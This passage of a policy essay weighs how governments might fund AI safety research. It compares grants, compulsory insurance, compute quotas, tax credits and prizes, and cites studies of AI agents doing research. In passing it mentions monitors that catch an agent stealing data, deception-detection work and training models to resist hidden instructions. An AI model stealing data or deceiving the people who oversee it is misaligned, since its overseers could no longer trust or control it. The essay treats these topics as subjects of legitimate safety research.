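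A two-year limit puts exploratory work at a disadvantage. A doctorate usually takes longer than that, and a team may spend the first year discovering that its original idea doesn't work. An expert who believed that a theory of deception would be very valuable in 2032 would still have had to give it a low score. The survey is therefore much more useful for deciding where a small, quick grant would help than for deciding where public money would do the most good over ten years.

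The survey also has no data on whether a company or charity would have provided the extra money, only on what experts said the money could achieve. It does suggest that public grants should displace little other funding for research on finding hidden abilities in models. A company facing strict rules for dangerous models may prefer not to discover that its model has such an ability, so it has less reason to pay for this research.

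### When refinement becomes cheap

Chen and colleagues' experiments with AI agents raise the possibility that refinement will soon need much less money from any funder. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost around $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour. The agents' figure excludes their graphics processors and the work of building the system.

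Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents found a method that beat the best human one for each of the seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

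A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the much less definite task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and plenty of computing power. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

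Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, but they lacked judgement about what to investigate. One planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model fees.

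Both studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference probably comes mostly from the task. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt, while the agents in the other study had to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like, as exploratory researchers do.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model and got similar failures, so a fault in their software is a less likely explanation.

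If refinement gets cheaper and exploration doesn't, the case for grants shifts towards exploration, even when the refinement mainly protects people outside the company doing it. Suppose an improvement is worth 50 to society, but a company would keep only 2.5 of that. The company won't pay for it at a cost of 10, but it will if AI agents bring the cost down to 2, and a grant would then only displace the company's money. Some refinement will remain unprofitable however little it costs, but a government could fund a lot of it with a small budget once costs are low.

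Agents also need benchmarks to aim at, preferably several for each fault. As agents become cheaper, good tests become more valuable, because anyone who has them can use them to produce a better-behaved model within days. A public funder might therefore achieve more by funding tests for faults that have none than by funding work to reduce faults that already have several.

It is hard to say how long people will keep their advantage in exploration. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts for many of the faults that the human experts later found. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their judgements to train agents to do better research. But both of the agents' papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

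Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that parts of safety research may stay difficult to automate because they involve "fuzzy" tasks. Unlike checking a proof, these tasks have no clear test of success. For example, researchers must use judgement to decide whether ten laboratory experiments show that a model will behave well once it controls a company's computers, and people are often bad at such judgements.

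Separate pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose five studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Agents built from the same model are more likely than a varied group of people to make the same mistake.

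Training agents to please human reviewers makes their errors harder to catch, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. In most sciences, somebody eventually notices an error when a later experiment fails, but with a dangerous AI system, people may discover it only after the system's release.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of the exploratory work, including inventing new research programmes. People would then act like a funding body, judging results and deciding where the money goes. That would make it more urgent to learn how to judge research that nobody fully understands, itself an exploratory problem that agents can't yet be trusted to solve.

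A grant awarded this year could therefore pay for work that AI can do cheaply before the grant ends. ARIA avoided a version of this problem by cancelling its specialised AI training. The risk is greatest for work whose results are easy to score. It seems smaller for theory, but the evidence comes from two papers and a model that developers are already replacing, so a funder would be unwise to assume the risk will stay smaller for five years.

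### Objections to spending more

Some critics think grants are too slow for a field that changes every few months. The Alignment Project took seven months from opening to announcing its winners, and some of the research will run until 2028. New ideas then take time to reach products. Five years passed between the experiments that made RLHF work with deep networks and OpenAI's use of it to make a commercial model follow instructions.

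A government can shorten the application process but can do little to speed up the research itself. If very powerful AI arrives within two or three years, a good deal of exploratory research will come too late, and the money would be better spent on tests and safeguards that are nearly ready. If it takes ten years, research that starts now has time to produce useful results. Since nobody knows which will happen, it makes sense to fund both kinds of work, and companies are less likely to have already started the long projects.

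Another objection is that public money would make the field worse. Large budgets attract people who describe their existing work as safety research. Once they are the majority, they review each other's papers and applications, and the field's standards drift away from what would make AI safer. These critics add that safety research is especially vulnerable because it has no reliable measure of success, whereas in medicine a drug that doesn't work eventually fails a trial.

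The danger is real, and expert review offers only limited protection against it. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which a leading AI conference had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A grant panel has even less evidence, because it judges research that hasn't been done yet.

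But most of this is an argument against growing the field too fast, which private money can also do. Charities rely on much the same experts, and a company's safety team can also convince itself that a favourite method is working. France pays for most of its mathematics with public money, and by 2022 it had won nearly as many Fields Medals as the United States. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs, though, so the comparison is reassuring mainly for the more mathematical parts of safety research. In other parts, a funder could limit the damage by raising its budget gradually, backing rival approaches and paying some researchers to try to refute the others' results.

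Others would delay grants until we know how advanced AI will work. Thirty years ago, many researchers expected it to follow rules written by people, and a large safety programme for such systems would have taught us little about today's language models. On this view, a small grant after the design becomes clear could achieve more than a much larger one now.

Whether to start now or wait depends on how likely today's research is to apply to advanced systems and how likely later research is to be finished in time. Nobody knows either probability. If they are 50% and 40%, and later research is certain to be relevant, starting now is slightly better, but with different guesses waiting would be. This comparison leaves out some benefits of starting early. Early research trains people who can change direction later, and it could help with today's models, which can already do damage, as the hacking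 of an Australian government website showed. Some of it would also still be useful if AI designs changed. For example, a method for estimating very rare failures might apply to almost any complicated machine.

The last objection is that the field is short of talent and good ideas, not money. *Expert Survey* gives this some support, listing a shortage of skilled researchers and doubt about what to work on alongside a lack of funds. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the highest-ranked kinds of work, such as testing for dangerous abilities, only five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. However, nobody had asked them that directly, and if better pay would attract more skilled researchers, the shortage of talent is partly a shortage of money.

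The Alignment Project's 41 unsuccessful finalists are more direct evidence that the field could have used more money. Funding all of them at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. If most of them deserved funding, the field could have used at least that much in a single year, on top of the £27 million it got. That doesn't mean it could have used £500 million. Until universities had trained more researchers, extra money beyond some point would mostly raise salaries, as Goolsbee found in defence.

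Grants are least useful when a project needs something that only an AI company has. Even a large grant won't let a team study how a company's newest model behaves during training if the company refuses access.

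## Would other instruments work better than grants?

A grant can't make an AI company open its models to outsiders or spend more of its own money on safety. To get those things, a government could require companies to buy insurance and to set aside computing power for safety research, or cut their taxes when they do more safety research. It could also make it easier for companies to work together, lend computers to outside researchers, or pay only for results.

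### Compulsory insurance

Trout's main proposal would require each of the few companies that build the most advanced models to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for specific catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with AI. They couldn't buy it from an insurer they own, as large companies often do, because such an insurer would do little to change its parent's behaviour.

Most ordinary insurers would refuse to sell this cover. After talking to some of them, Trout expects a few might offer several hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10% of the sum insured. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage AI companies to form a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. If the companies didn't form one, the government would make the insurance industry cover them through a joint association. Either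 way, one specialised insurer would probably cover all the leading developers.

An insurer that covered all AI developers would have a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer has. When one developer pays for research, its rivals get part of the benefit. The insurer would get that part too, because it pays the claims whichever company has the accident. It also has no stake in which developer wins the most customers.

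Suppose the insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that uses up its cover. The insurer would expect to pay $100 million a year in claims. Research that cuts the risk by a tenth would save it $10 million a year. If each developer had a different insurer, the same research would save each insurer only $2 million a year.

Competing insurers might not keep even that much, since a rival that hadn't paid for the research could offer the safer developer a lower premium. A mutual insurer avoids this problem because any savings go back to the developers that own it.

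But the insurer gains nothing from preventing harm above the policy limit. If each disaster in the example would do $200 billion of harm, the research would be worth $1 billion a year to society, and the insurer would save 1% of that. The developers that own a mutual would gain somewhat more, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them. Even so, an insurance mandate does much more to get developers to fund research that also benefits their rivals than to make them account for harm to the public.

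Trout's best precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Three insurance associations set it up, which means many more companies cooperated than Trout suggests when he says that three major insurers with 80% of the market founded it.

The institute also rates headlights, and found that cars with good headlights had about a fifth fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones. A driver gains little from headlights that don't dazzle other people, but an insurer may also be covering those people. Trout admits that this kind of cooperation between insurers is unusual.

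The IIHS mostly studies cars that people can already buy, and it can check its ratings against millions of insurance claims. An AI insurer would start with few customers and no claims for catastrophes. It would also have little reason to look far beyond its customers' current models. Trout accepts that insurers won't fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on those models. He expects them to support dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents and possibly interpretability. His list leaves out much of the work on formal guarantees, where his argument for public grants is strongest.

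Some legal scholars doubt that insurers reduce harm much. Insurance can make people careless because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid liability rather than accidents. By Trout's account, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers against cyberattacks hired lawyers who buried damning information. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to find it very hard to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout replies that an insurer can require particular precautions even when it can't price the risk precisely, as cyber insurers did with a second proof of identity at login.

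Insurance has a mixed record of preventing accidents in other industries. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had liability insurance when it had its accident in 1979. The industry founded its mutual insurer afterwards, and Trout thinks mutuals are better at preventing losses. In the pollution studies he cites, insurance seems to reduce rare, serious accidents such as oil spills, but it sometimes increases small, frequent ones. This supports his decision to limit the insurance mandate to catastrophes.

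Under a negligence rule, an insurance mandate could also discourage some of the research it is meant to encourage. Courts applying that rule usually compare a company's precautions with the best practice in its industry. If an insurer paid for research that revealed a better precaution, every customer that hadn't adopted it might become liable. A monopoly insurer could therefore save money by not funding the research. For this reason, Trout recommends strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful.

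Insurance might not save taxpayers money either. Trout reported in January 2026 that some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare to cover catastrophic losses too large for private insurers, as it did for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests government backstops for catastrophes, and a mutual insurer for developers. A government that charged too little for this protection would be subsidising the risk.

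Trout works for an AI insurance company. The monopoly he proposes might well go to someone else, but a mandate would probably raise demand for the expertise his employer sells.

### Compulsory shares of computing power

A government could instead require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company that initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator who wants more for safety must decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research.

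The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the chance that people lose control of AI during it is 75%. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The regulator may delay progress by up to a year and may deprive customers of up to 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months.

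If H is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger at any moment to e^(−S) of what it would otherwise be. If the company spends a share s of its computing power on safety, S grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s / 0.05)]

The first half inside the brackets represents learning that needs no special computing power, such as what the company learns from watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to just under 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. But the gain accumulates, so after 18 months safety knowledge has reduced the danger to 12% of what it would otherwise be, compared with 21% if the share had stayed at 5%.

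It's better to do much of the extra safety research early, because what researchers learn in the second month reduces the danger in every later month, and customers lose less by giving up computing power while the models are still relatively weak. If the company takes the extra computing power from customers and uses more of it at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. H falls by about half in both cases.

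These results describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real danger. The 75% is an assumption, and so is the effectiveness of safety research, which Gan chose so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would reduce the risk to 40%. If safety research is less effective than that, the improvement would be smaller. The main version of the model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts. The model is more useful for deciding how to divide and time safety research, assuming it works, than for finding out whether it works.

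Taking the computing power from capability research would also give safety researchers more time before each more dangerous model arrives, but customers would wait longer for better models. Which source harms customers less depends on how much of the company's computing power they could use once capability research no longer needs it. In the main scenario, customers lose less when the computing power comes from their share if they could later use more than 63.5% of the company's total. But one leading company's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its computing spending going to things other than paying customers. When capability research already takes that much, cutting it causes a shorter delay, and Gan finds that customers then lose less if the computing power comes from capability research.

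Enforcement would be difficult. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but would find it much harder to tell whether the training is for safety or capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions can count as both, as it did with OpenAI's InstructGPT. A company that had to triple its safety share could relabel some of its existing work to comply. An inspector would need to understand the experiments, and the company would have a strong incentive to describe them as safety work.

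A voluntary promise is even easier to abandon. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team's work over four years, but it later disbanded the team.

Gan's model also treats all safety research as the same, so it can't show what a quota would do for exploratory work. The company would still choose the projects, and it could meet the quota with many small improvements to established training methods. Mathematicians working on formal guarantees might need little computing power, so a quota wouldn't help them much. A quota is better suited to experiments on the largest models, which outsiders can't run.

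### Joint research and competition law

If several companies would benefit from the same research, they could share the cost without public money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to do this, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, pooling computing power and jointly building models for safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, have also agreed to share some safety information.

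Competition law makes companies wary of going further. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. The government's general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors lapsed that year. Felstead argues that fear of an investigation can stop companies from cooperating even when they would be doing nothing wrong.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Two companies that study how to detect deception don't need to discuss prices or release dates. But if they exchange detailed development plans, they might learn enough to compete less. An agreement to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold is the most legally doubtful, because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output. American law has given joint research some protection since 1984. Courts must weigh its benefits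 against its harm to competition, and companies that register a venture can limit the damages they might owe. Fear of competition law therefore explains the lack of agreed pauses better than it explains the lack of joint research.

Felstead suggests new legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research, along with clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would cost very little, so a government could issue it regardless of what it decided about grants. Regulators would have to make sure that companies didn't use a safety project to coordinate prices or divide up customers.

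Even legal cooperation has limits. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that plan research together do more of it only when over half of its benefit would otherwise leak to a rival. Cooperation also doesn't help when a precaution protects only strangers, because something worth nothing to each company is worth nothing to the group. The companies might still pay for it to protect their common reputation, but then they would care most about preventing accidents that the public could trace to them.

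### Tax credits

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. The company chooses the project and pays most of the cost, while taxpayers cover the rest. No committee has to compare proposals, so a credit can support many projects quickly. Trout mentions several proposals to use the tax system for AI safety but doesn't assess them.

A credit works best when a company is close to funding the research on its own. If a project costs 10 and the company would capture benefits of 7.5, any credit above 25% makes it profitable. If the company would capture only 2.5, the credit would have to exceed 75%. Few governments would offer that much to a large technology company, so research that mainly protects people outside the company would still not get done.

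With a tax credit, taxpayers also pay for research that would have happened anyway. Suppose AI companies spend $500 million a year on safety research and a 20% credit leads them to spend $600 million. The government gives up $120 million in tax to get $100 million of extra research. If it gave the credit only for spending above the previous year's level, it would give up $20 million for the same increase. But companies could then delay some projects or relabel others to make the increase look larger.

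Tax credits for research in general have worked reasonably well. Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of credit led to about a dollar of extra research. But a safety credit would require tax inspectors to decide what counts as safety as well as what counts as research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label capability research as safety research. The government could borrow the US National Science Foundation's rule excluding safety gains that come mainly from better general performance, but an expert panel can apply it to a few dozen projects more easily than a tax office can to thousands.

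A tax credit is also worth little to an unprofitable company unless the government pays it in cash, and several AI companies lose a great deal of money. Universities and charities are the organisations most likely to do exploratory work that no company expects to profit from, but they generally pay no tax on their research, so they would get nothing.

### Computers and models for outside researchers

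University researchers often have good ideas but lack the computers to test them. In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional reported that Stanford had a few hundred of Nvidia's best AI chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The United States had just begun a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers subsidised access to cloud computing. Its planners estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year.

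That is far more than any government spends on safety grants, though the resource was meant for all kinds of AI research. Under such a scheme, researchers propose experiments, a committee shares out the computing time, and taxpayers pay. The operator can easily check how many hours a project used, but would find it harder to check whether the project was mainly about safety. A general facility would also help capability research.

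Hyperdimensional also claimed that companies had already tried most of the ideas that academics were working on. If that's true, academics would use public computers to repeat a good deal of work that companies had already done. The repetition could still be useful, because a university would normally publish results that a company had kept secret.

Public computers can't replace access to the companies' newest models, and researchers would need to do more than chat with those models. Someone who studies interpretability needs to see a model's internal activity, and someone who tests its safeguards may need to retrain it.

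Giving researchers access to a company's model requires little government spending, but the company has to protect the model from theft and may see embarrassing results published. A company that controls access can choose sympathetic researchers or ask them to hold back a paper. A government could require access by law or make it a condition of public contracts, with an independent body choosing the researchers. The government would then have to check that the company had provided the same model it was selling or using internally. Researchers would get access that money alone can't secure, but they would still need salaries, so access works best together with grants.

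### Prizes and promises to buy

A government or charity that offers a prize sets the goal and lets researchers choose how to reach it. It pays only if someone succeeds, so it doesn't have to guess which team has the best idea. But it must describe success in advance, clearly enough for judges to recognise it.

In safety research, it is hard to choose a test on which to base a prize. Chen and colleagues' AI agents, for example, trained a model to resist hidden instructions on one benchmark, but the model hardly improved on another benchmark for the same fault. A sponsor that tied its prize to the first benchmark would have paid for a gain that hardly carried over to the second. Using several kinds of secret tests would make this less likely, but somebody would have to pay for those tests first.

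Prizes also leave the risk with the researchers. Suppose a team would need to spend £1.5 million to compete for a £10 million prize and thinks it has a 10% chance of winning. Its expected winnings are £1 million, so it stays out. A £20 million prize would raise its expected winnings to £2 million, but the team would still need someone to lend it £1.5 million for a project that would probably fail. A large company could afford the gamble more easily than a university group.

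Smaller prizes can bring in new ideas. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows, even when a false answer would please people more. The judges looked for situations where each proposal would fail. They received almost 200 proposals and paid out $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, so the prizes went mostly to promising partial ideas. The competition was exploratory and cheap, but it asked for written proposals rather than years of work.

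A purchase commitment suits expensive development better. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Companies received the money only for vaccines they supplied. Similar vaccines already existed for rich countries, so companies mainly had to adapt them and build enough factories.

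A government could similarly promise to buy software that monitors AI agents if the software passed independent tests. Companies would then have a customer for a precaution they can't sell now. But the government would have to specify what it wanted to buy. It could do this for a monitor by setting how often it must catch an agent stealing data, but nobody can yet specify a theory that explains when a model will deceive people. A promise also works only if companies believe that the next government will keep it.

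### Matching the instrument to the research

The table is a judgement about where each instrument would do the most good, since governments have hardly tried most of them for AI safety. Grants appear to be the only instrument that can pay researchers in advance for exploratory work that nobody expects to sell or insure. Compulsory insurance or a purchase commitment could replace some of the grant money for shared tests and other routine work that protects outsiders.

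| Instrument | Exploratory or refining? | How much of the benefit could a company capture? | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Exploratory, and refining that nobody would sell | Little | Researchers get the money before anyone knows whether the work will succeed |
| Compulsory insurance | Mostly refining | Little for one developer, more for a shared insurer | The insurer pays for accidents at every developer, but only up to the policy limit |
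| Compulsory share of computing power | Mostly refining, with some exploratory experiments | A lot or a little, though companies would prefer a lot | Companies can run experiments on models that outsiders don't have |
| Joint research | Either | Too little for one company, enough for a group | Companies share the cost of findings that rivals would copy anyway |
| Tax credits | Mostly refining | Almost enough to pay for the work | A small subsidy makes a nearly profitable project worthwhile |
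| Public computing power | Either, if it involves experiments | Little | Universities can test ideas they couldn't afford to test |
| Access to companies' models | Either, especially interpretability and evaluation | Little | Researchers can study faults that small models don't have |
| Prizes | Either, if judges can recognise success | Little | The sponsor doesn't have to choose a method or a team |
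| Purchase commitments | Refining | Little until a government promises to buy | Companies get a customer for a precaution they couldn't otherwise sell |
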